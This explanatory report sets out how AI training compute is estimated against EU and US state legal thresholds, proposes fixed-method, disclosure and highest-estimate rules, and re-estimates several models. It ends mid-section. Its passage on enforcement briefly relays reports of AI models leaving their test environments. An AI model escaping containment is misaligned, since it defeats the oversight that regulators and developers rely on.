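# Accounting-style consistency rules for estimating AI training compute

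## How training compute is estimated and the three rules proposed for it

Accounting-style consistency rules for training compute are proposed limits on how freely an AI developer may choose its method of estimating the computation used to train a model. The idea comes from financial reporting, where companies can also choose among several acceptable methods of calculating a figure, but standards such as IAS 8 restrict how they change methods. AI developers face few such restrictions, although several laws now impose duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold. Developers make these estimates themselves, and two reasonable methods can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

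### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time as it processes a large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the heaviest European duties begin.

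Heim and Koessler favor attaching duties to training compute mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, cloud providers can check it from outside, and small developers who cannot afford large runs stay out of scope. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for risk, useful for identifying models that need a closer look but too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs. Consistent counting would not fix another problem, raised by writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind. They argue that the proxy has been getting worse because newer techniques, such as reasoning training, add more capability per operation than the initial training run does.

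The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, use training compute as an indicative criterion. They treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but these duties apply in the meantime.

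In the United States, state laws set a threshold ten times higher. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the same threshold for Illinois. In California and New York, developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither state's definition specifies how to estimate the number of operations.

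Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for estimating training compute. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% gap between two methods equals less than two months of growth. This argument is fair for the frontier as a whole, because if growth continues, the next generation of models will exceed any fixed threshold by either method. It is much weaker for a particular model near the threshold, because the duties apply in full or not at all, and a developer planning a run knows the threshold in advance.

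### The two formulas

The Commission's guidelines describe two approaches. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time for which they ran, in seconds.
- H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the training run achieved on average.

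Utilisation is always well below 100% in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the typical range for language models at 20% to 60%. At full speed, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly that of an NVIDIA H100, would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The estimate would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 0.91 × 10^25 at 35%, so the European presumption would apply in the first case but not the second.

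The architecture-based method, which Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, ignores the machines and counts the operations that the model's design requires:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model trains on. A token counts each time the model trains on it.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about 4 operations per parameter, 2 to carry the error signal back through the network and 2 to calculate the adjustment to the parameter. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens.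 The formula gives 6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

The formula is an approximation. It fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. The formula also omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text.

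The two methods are less independent than they look. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens that a run processes per second, divided by the number it could process at peak speed. The actual rate is D/L. The peak rate is (N × H)/(6 × P), since each token costs 6 × P operations. Dividing one by the other gives

U = (6 × P × D)/(N × L × H)

and putting this into the hardware formula returns C = 6 × P × D exactly. So a developer that derives its utilisation in this way has one estimate, written in two forms. The methods come apart when utilisation has some other origin, for instance a rule-of-thumb percentage or software that records how busy the chips were, or when somebody uses a more exact cost per token than 6 × P.

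According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods give similar totals when full information is available. Earlier work they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, even where some inputs were guesses. They recommend that regulators use the hardware-based method because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a model's design, which developers tend to guard. They would use the other method as a cross-check. They also stress that both methods yield approximations, so a regulator has no exact count to check a developer's choice against.

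### Boundary, method and inputs

Three separate decisions go into a reported total.

The boundary is the decision about which activities count as training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model) unless that data is publicly accessible. It does not count the compute used to train a large "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Such choices can change the total substantially. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

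The method is the formula used to estimate training compute. The Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%.

The inputs are the values that go into the formula, and some of them require judgement. Utilisation is the most obvious example. Peak speed is another, because a chip's peak roughly doubles when it switches to a number format half as long, and many training runs mix formats. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimator also has to decide how many parameters to count as active.

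This section covers method and inputs, and discusses the boundary only where it decides a result. The boundary still limits what consistency can achieve, because two developers with the same method and equally careful inputs will report different totals if they draw the boundary differently.

### The three rules

- The fixed-method rule: the developer declares one estimation method and uses it for every model and every report. It may change the method only on stated grounds.
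- The input-disclosure rule: the developer discloses every input, so that a reader can recompute the figure by another method.
- The highest-estimate rule: the developer calculates the figure by several prescribed methods and reports the highest.

An example with two models shows how differently the methods work. The numbers are invented, but the gaps between the methods, 22% and 26%, are well within the factor of two mentioned above. All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold is 1.

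| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based estimate | 0.9 | 1.2 | |
| Architecture-based estimate | 1.1 | 0.95 | |
| Reported under free choice | 0.9 | 0.95 | none |
| Reported under a fixed hardware-based method | 0.9 | 1.2 | Model 2 |
| Reported under a fixed architecture-based method | 1.1 | 0.95 | Model 1 |
| Reported under the highest-estimate rule | 1.1 | 1.2 | both |

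If the developer is free to choose a method for each model, it uses the hardware-based method for Model 1 and the architecture-based method for Model 2, and neither model reaches the threshold. Each estimate is defensible by itself. Under the fixed-method rule, the developer must use the same method for both models, so one of them exceeds the threshold. Which one depends on the method, so a developer that already knows all four estimates when it declares its method can choose which model stays below the threshold. Under the highest-estimate rule, both models exceed it.

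### The general form

The example treats each method as if it gave a single number, whereas inputs are uncertain and each method really gives a range. Let l_i be the lowest value that a developer can defend under method i, using the most favourable inputs that would survive a regulator's questions. The lowest figure it can report for a model is then:

- under free choice, the smallest of the l_i;
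- under a fixed method j, l_j;
- under the highest-estimate rule, the largest of the l_i.

The figure under a fixed method can never be lower than under free choice or higher than under the highest-estimate rule. It may well equal the free-choice figure. If the hardware-based method gives the lower value for every model a developer trains, the developer can declare that method and report the same figures as under free choice. The fixed-method rule raises a figure above its free-choice value only when different methods give the lower value for different models, as in the table, or when a later model turns out differently from what the developer expected when it chose its method. The rule has no effect on a developer with a single model and no earlier declaration.

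The highest-estimate rule does not depend on such luck, but it guarantees less than its name suggests. It stops developers from choosing between methods, but they can still choose the inputs that give each method's lowest defensible estimate. Suppose the hardware-based estimate of 1.2 for Model 2 assumes 40% utilisation, and the developer can also defend 32%. That estimate then falls to 0.96. The architecture-based estimate is 0.95, so the highest estimate is 0.96 and Model 2 is back under the threshold.

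Input disclosure changes none of these minimums, so the developer of Model 1 can still report 0.9. But a reader who has the parameter count and the number of tokens can calculate 1.1 and ask why the two figures differ. In the EU the difference could matter because, if a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. It is less clear how the Commission would treat a provider whose own estimate was below the threshold and within the permitted margin. Disclosure would also have to cover models that their developers estimate to be below the threshold, because the duty to notify currently starts at 10^25 FLOP and a developer that reports 0.9 would have no notification to send.

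## What the EU guidelines of 2025 let a developer choose

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 explains how providers should estimate training compute. Paragraphs 117 to 122 cover what to count, and paragraphs 123 to 133 cover how to count it. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

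### The choice of method

Paragraph 123 lets providers use any method, so long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission expects them to document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainties. Paragraph 124 offers the hardware-based and architecture-based methods and lets providers use whichever is "appropriate to what is being estimated".

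That wording lets a provider mix methods within one model. It could estimate pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by multiplying parameters by tokens. It could then estimate reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, by counting chip-hours. Mixing methods can be sensible because the standard token formula fits reinforcement learning poorly. But the total combines two kinds of error, and no one can check it with a single formula. The Commission does not require the cross-check that Erben and colleagues recommend.

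Paragraph 125 removes one choice by requiring developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Without this rule, a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers could argue that each operation should count as half of a 16-bit one, and halve its total.

The rule does not specify which peak speed to use in the hardware formula. Paragraph 126 gives a method for averaging the peak speeds of different types of chip, weighted by the number of each, but not for averaging over different number formats on the same chip. Suppose a chip spends half of a run in a 16-bit format, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and half in an 8-bit format, with a peak of 2 × 10^15. The average peak is 1.5 × 10^15. A developer that enters the 16-bit peak for the whole run, at the same utilisation percentage, reports a third less compute than one that enters the average. The paragraph also calls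 for average utilisation without defining how to measure it, and the Commission's hardware-based examples assume 50%.

Another gap arises when developers recalculate activations, the intermediate results that a network produces in the forward pass and needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds roughly one more forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter per token. The chips then perform about 8 × P × D operations, while the standard formula counts 6 × P × D.

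Paragraph 122 lists this recomputation among the compute that "need not be included", so a developer may leave it out but does not have to. A developer that measures how busy its chips were will include the extra operations unless it corrects for them, while one that uses the standard formula will leave them out. The first figure is up to a third higher, and both figures comply with the guidelines.

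The standard formula is less reliable for long texts because it omits the comparisons between tokens. The Commission allows this omission for "large" models, where it makes little difference. A footnote defines a model as large if it has well over one twelfth as many parameters as there are tokens in its input context, the text it can process at once. This appears to be a slip, because any modern language model would qualify as large. With a context of 96,000 tokens, a model would need well over 8,000 parameters, and even the smallest language model among the Commission's examples has 600 million.

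The comparison that matters is with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. In a standard design, each layer has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the width, so the forward pass costs about 24 × d² operations per token in that layer. Comparing a token with the ones before it costs about another 2 × n × d, where n is the context length. The ratio of the second cost to the first is

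n / (12 × d)

For a model with a width of 8,000, the omitted operations add about 8% at a context of 8,000 tokens. At 96,000 tokens they add 100%, so the formula includes only half of the operations. Most pre-training uses much shorter contexts, so the error is small for most models. A developer that trains heavily on long documents could have a large error but could still use the formula under the footnote as written. It would have to judge for itself whether the result was still within 30%.

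### The 30% margin

The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if a provider reports R, the true value may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. The highest figure with two significant digits below the 10^25 FLOP threshold is 9.9 × 10^24, and 1.3 times that is 1.287 × 10^25. A provider can therefore report a figure below the threshold for a run of up to 1.287 × 10^25 FLOP and stay within the margin.

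If the true value is T, the reported figure can be anywhere from T/1.3 to T/0.7, or from 23% below the true value to 43% above it. The table shows this in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| True training compute | Lowest figure within the margin | Highest figure within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.71 |
| 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.84 |
| 1.40 | 1.08 | 2.00 |

Two developers that performed the same number of operations could report figures that differ by a factor of 1.86. The margin also would not have helped with the two invented models discussed earlier, because their lower estimates, 0.9 and 0.95, allow for true values of up to 1.17 and 1.24, which covers the higher estimates of 1.1 and 1.2.

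The margin does not entitle providers to choose the low end of the range. The Commission allows it because compute can be hard to estimate precisely, for example before training is complete. A provider that believes its run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can tell that it is over the threshold. The threshold is also set in the Act itself, which bases the presumption of systemic risk on the compute used and contains no margin.

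The phrase "overall error margin" supports the stricter reading. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1.15 × 10^25, with an uncertainty of 20% either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.92 × 10^25 to 1.38 × 10^25. If the developer reports 0.92 × 10^25, the 30% margin covers true values only up to 1.20 × 10^25. The lowest figure whose margin covers the whole range is 1.38 × 10^25 / 1.3, or 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. On this reading, a developer may report a figure below 10^25 only if it can rule out a true value of 1.3 × 10^25 or more.

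The guidelines do not specify whether the reported figure must be the middle of the provider's range, or how sure the provider must be that the true figure lies within the margin. "Best judgement" also makes the provider's own opinion the test. To show that a low figure was not the provider's best judgement, the Commission would need evidence such as a higher internal estimate, and it would depend largely on the provider's own records to find one.

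### One estimate and the next

Nothing in the annex requires a provider to use the same estimation method from one model to the next, so the fixed-method rule would be entirely new. A provider may use chip-hours this year and parameters and tokens next year without giving a reason. It also has no duty to recalculate earlier figures after changing methods, which would be the equivalent of an accounting restatement.

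Providers may change estimation methods during a project. Under paragraph 31, they should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total reaches that threshold. But the monitoring need not use the same method as the forecast, so a developer that uses more chip-hours than planned could recalculate from token counts instead.

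The closest thing to a duty to correct old figures applies to a provider that notifies the Commission of a model but persuades it that the model poses no systemic risk. That provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have been based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. This duty doesn't cover a provider that never notified, because the Commission made no decision that could be reopened.

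Mixing estimation methods is a particular problem when a rule depends on a ratio. Under paragraph 63, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose the original developer reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification took 1.8 × 10^24. The ratio is 30%, so the modifier has no provider's duties. If the modifier's own method would have given 5 × 10^24 for the original, the ratio would be 36% and the duties would apply. When both figures come from the same method, an error that inflates them by the same factor cancels out. The guidelines do not require the modifier to use the original developer's method.

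If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a fixed one instead: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The fixed figure avoids the mismatch but does not reflect the size of the actual model.

The guidelines also have no counterpart to the highest-estimate rule, since they require only one estimate by one method. The duty to document is a partial counterpart to the input-disclosure rule, but how much it reveals depends on who can read the documents, which the Act determines.

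### What the AI Act requires providers to disclose

The Act's text as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission with the information needed to show that its model has met the condition for systemic risk. Under the guidelines, this information is the compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. A provider that estimates its compute to be below the threshold does not have to send this information.

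Article 53 partly fills this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities on request. This also applies to models below 10^25 FLOP. The minimum contents, set by Annex XI of the Act, include the number of parameters, the number of data points, the training time and the computational resources used in training, for which the annex gives the number of floating-point operations as an example.

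The Model Documentation Form is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance. On the form, providers give the measured or estimated amount of computation and, as long as the Commission has not prescribed a method, describe the one they used. They also give the training time in hardware days, meaning days of use added up across the chips of each type.

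A completed form would let the AI Office check a dense language model's compute estimate by both methods. The Office could calculate 6 × P × D from the number of parameters and tokens, and multiply the hardware days by each chip's peak speed and a plausible utilisation. The Office might still lack the actual utilisation, the number formats and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters, unless the provider included them in its description of the method.

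This comes close to the input-disclosure rule, except that only the regulator sees the inputs. The Act keeps the documentation confidential, so competitors, researchers and customers cannot recompute the figure. Most open-source models are exempt from the duty, because Article 53 applies it to them only if they pose systemic risk. An open-source provider whose estimate is below 10^25 therefore does not have to notify or keep the documents that the AI Office would need to test the estimate. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but the number of training tokens and chip-hours may remain unknown.

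The European Commission can also request documentation and information from providers, according to its *Article 91* page. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, adds that a request can cover any further information needed to show compliance. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office could use this power to obtain the inputs to a developer's estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would first need some reason to choose that model.

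### The power to prescribe a method

The Commission could restrict the choice of method without a new act of Parliament. Article 53(5) lets it adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law, on "measurement and calculation methodologies". The stated aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation". A fixed method is meant to make figures comparable, and a figure is verifiable only if someone can see the inputs, so Article 53(5) arguably already provides a legal basis for two of the three rules.

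The reach of Article 53(5) is less certain. It concerns the documentation under Annex XI, in particular the entries on compute and energy use, while the duty to notify comes from Articles 51 and 52. A method prescribed for the documentation would therefore not automatically apply to the threshold. In practice, though, a provider would find it hard to defend a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in its documentation and 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the threshold, unless the two figures covered different compute. The guidelines themselves use a narrower boundary for models without systemic risk, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

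A technical standard could have a similar effect. Under Article 53(4), a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If a standard included a method for estimating compute, providers would have a reason to adopt that method voluntarily.

There was no sign by late 2026 that the European Commission had used its power over calculation methods. The page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set detailed rules a year later, but they govern model evaluations and the procedure for fines. They allow the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and source code. The weights would reveal the number of parameters, but the AI Office would have to find the tokens and chip-hours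 used in training in the provider's records.

The Commission may amend the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. Before publication, it raised the threshold for a general-purpose model tenfold, from the 10^22 FLOP proposed in the consultation draft to 10^23, as shown in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explained in a footnote that the draft's examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models it wanted to cover. The guidelines contain no rule on whether providers should recalculate older estimates if the Commission later revises the counting method.

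### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as an escalating sequence that begins with requests for information.

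The AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably closer to the events, because he is a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and copyright.

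Neither account mentions a request about training compute or how it is estimated. Mätzler comes closest, saying that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. For most providers, that check starts with a compute estimate. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. If the AI Office used providers' own notifications to decide whom to ask, a low estimate would also have spared a developer those questions.

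Recent events have pushed enforcement towards how models behave. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade publication relaying a report by the news site Heise, links formal requests to incidents in which models left their test environments. It also reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on information from providers. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous whatever its compute figure. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, including its capabilities. For a very capable model just below the threshold, this may be more useful than arguing about utilisation.

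Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the AI Office may have no documented estimate for an older model to compare with a new one, which would make it harder to tell whether the developer has changed its method.

### State laws in the United States

The American state laws leave still more to the developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition that gives no method or margin of error for the 10^26 threshold. But it does specify that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 does not require a developer to document how it arrived at its total.

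California's required transparency report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it does not require a compute figure. A developer above the threshold can therefore comply without publishing its estimate, and one that considers itself below the threshold does not have to file a report. The fixed-method rule would have no series of figures to apply to under these laws until a legislature required developers to report them.

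The state laws could be stricter in a dispute because they allow no margin. A developer in California cannot point to an official 30% tolerance if evidence shows that its run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The run's compute would be a question of fact, and each side could bring an expert with a different method. A dispute would begin only if somebody suspected the developer and could obtain its training records.

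Illinois plans to add audits from 2028 under its SB 315. Auditors could examine how a covered developer counts compute, and might notice a change of method between its models. But if the audit duty falls only on developers that the law already covers, auditors would not check a developer whose own estimate keeps all its models below 10^26. To catch that case, a law would also have to make developers near the threshold submit their estimates for checking.

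## Three published models and two EU examples estimated again

The European Commission's annex ends with worked estimates for eight unnamed models, Models A to H, which the Commission used to justify the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. It calculated six of the estimates by multiplying parameters by tokens, and the other two, for Models B and H, by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Other reasonable choices of method or inputs put both B and H below the threshold. Two much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, can also be estimated by either method because their developers published both sets of inputs.

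### Model H

The European Commission describes Model H as a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its model card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model, reports 370,000 hours of training on NVIDIA H100 chips. The Commission takes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, apparently rounded down.)

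This description appears to match Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in September 2024. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the same chip and the same 370,000 hours. It also gives 1.23 billion parameters and "up to" 9 trillion tokens of pre-training data, which is enough for an architecture-based estimate:

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the hardware-based figure and is below the threshold. Model H used the most compute of the eight examples according to the Commission's estimate, but the least according to the formula that the Commission applied to six of the others, slightly less than Model A's 7.5 × 10^22.

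The gap is far outside the Commission's 30% margin, so the two figures cannot both be good estimates of the same quantity. Either the assumed utilisation is badly wrong, or the chips spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

Utilisation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP in 370,000 hours. Utilisation would have to be 5% for the architecture-based figure to cover all of the chips' work, but the typical range for language models is 20% to 60%. Even at 20%, the hardware-based estimate is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Within the typical range, utilisation therefore accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, leaving a factor of 4 unexplained.

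The same model card allows a rough check, because it also covers Llama 3.2 3B. That model has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as the 1B model, and Meta gives the same token count for both. But training it took 460,000 hours, only 1.24 times as many. If the chips had spent nearly all their time training the model itself, at a steady utilisation, the hours would have grown roughly in line with the parameters. Suppose instead that each model needed a fixed number of hours, F, plus k hours for every billion parameters:

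F + 1.23 × k = 370,000

F + 3.21 × k = 460,000

This gives k = 45,500 and F = 314,000. Training a billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and 45,500 hours at full speed would provide 1.62 × 10^23. The work that grew with model size therefore ran at about 33% utilisation, which is ordinary. On this reading, the assumed 50% inflates the Commission's estimate by a factor of 1.5, and work outside the formula accounts for the remaining factor of 6.6.

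The split is only a rough indication, because two data points always fit a straight line and the 1B model may have used its chips less efficiently than the 3B model. It still suggests that the boundary matters more here than the utilisation.

### Teachers and inherited weights

Meta trained both small models partly to match the logits of two larger "teacher" models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Logits are scores for every possible next token. The teachers only run forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token, but they have many more parameters than the small models. Running the 8B teacher over all 9 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as training the 1B model. The 70B teacher would take 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all the compute the chips could have delivered in 370,000 hours at full speed.

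Meta lists 86,000 hours for the teachers' logit generation in addition to the training hours, as its overall total of 916,000 hours is the sum of 370,000, 460,000 and 86,000. These 86,000 hours therefore cannot explain the missing hours. At 50% utilisation, they amount to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for both teachers to process only about 1 trillion tokens. Either the teachers covered a small part of the data, or they did further work within the training hours. The card does not give enough detail to tell which.

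The result depends on whether to count the teachers' passes. Adding half of the separate 86,000 hours to the architecture-based estimate gives 1.4 × 10^23, above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's forward passes but not the compute used to train it. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training but does not mention its forward passes. Under the narrower boundary for models without systemic risk, a provider could argue either that the teachers' outputs contribute directly to parameter updates, because the updates depend on them, or that they are an input like any other training data.

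Inherited weights raise a similar problem. Meta says that it used distillation after pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to leave a smaller one. So the 1B model started with weights from a larger model, which the card does not name. If that model was Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta trained it on the 15.6 trillion tokens that the reference page *Llama 3.1* gives for the Llama 3 family, the weights had already taken

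6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This would be more than the Commission's entire estimate for Model H. Paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines includes the compute used to train weights that a provider reuses, while paragraph 122 excludes the compute used to train a distillation teacher. Llama 3.1 8B would be both a source of reused weights and a distillation teacher. Paragraph 121 also concerns cumulative compute, the broader measure for the systemic-risk threshold, and it is not clear that it applies to the lower threshold.

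The fixed-method rule would not settle any of this, because a developer that always used the architecture-based method could consistently report 6.6 × 10^22 for this model. The highest-estimate rule would produce 6.6 × 10^23, mainly because the hardware-based method counts all the work the chips did, including any outside the boundary. Disclosure works better here than either rule because the card's inputs let any reader find the tenfold gap, although they don't explain it.

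### Model B

Model B is a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. It has 1 billion parameters, and according to the European Commission, its model card reports 200,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex rounds this to 10^23. The criterion is compute *greater* than 10^23, so the rounding hides which side of the threshold the model is on. The estimate falls to 0.86 × 10^23 at 40% utilisation and equals the threshold at 46%.

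A provider could easily justify 40%. Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, which would include an image model. Epoch AI's current guide, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. Model B falls below the threshold at most values in that range.

The table shows both EU examples at different utilisations, in units of 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is 1.

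| Assumed utilisation | Model H | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 7.9 | 1.30 |

Utilisation in real training runs varies about as much as the figures in the table. The values Epoch AI collected include 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, a factor of 2.3 from lowest to highest. These values are fairly old, and Epoch noted at the time that utilisation at leading laboratories was improving quickly.

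The Commission had to assume a utilisation percentage because it was working from a model card. A developer can calculate its own utilisation from its training speed, so it should rarely need a rule of thumb. But the guidelines allow utilisation that is "achieved or expected", and the examples include no warning against using a customary figure after training is complete. A developer that had achieved 55% utilisation on Model B's hardware could assume 40% and report 0.86 × 10^23 instead of 1.19 × 10^23. Under the input-disclosure rule, it would at least have to show where the 40% came from.

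Epoch AI found that profilers, which are programs that count operations as a model runs, could be very inaccurate. Some miscounted operations and others omitted certain types. None of the profilers it tried met its needs for measuring a full training run. A rule requiring developers to measure utilisation would therefore also need to specify how.

Model B is also hard to cross-check. Erben and colleagues point out that some image models use the same parameters repeatedly on different parts of an image, so the number of operations depends on image size as well as parameter count. An architecture-based estimate would need the operations per pass and the number of passes, and the Commission gives neither. A highest-estimate rule would have to specify a second method for such models, since 6 × P × D may not fit them.

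### Llama 3.1 405B

With Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in that family, the methods agree much better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, explains that Meta chose a standard dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. The simple formula therefore suits it well:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count that includes the comparisons between tokens. That count is 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher. The difference is small because most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000 tokens.

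Detailed counts can differ too. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the model list 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one training sequence. If that sequence has 8,192 tokens, as in NVIDIA's throughput example, this comes to 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token, compared with 2.43 × 10^12 under the simple formula. The total over 15.6 trillion tokens is 4.13 × 10^25 operations, slightly higher than Erben and colleagues' figure even though it does not account for the longer texts. The two counts probably treat some operations differently.

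For the hardware-based estimate, Meta has reported 30.84 million H100 hours and a utilisation of about 40% in the main pre-training phase:

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

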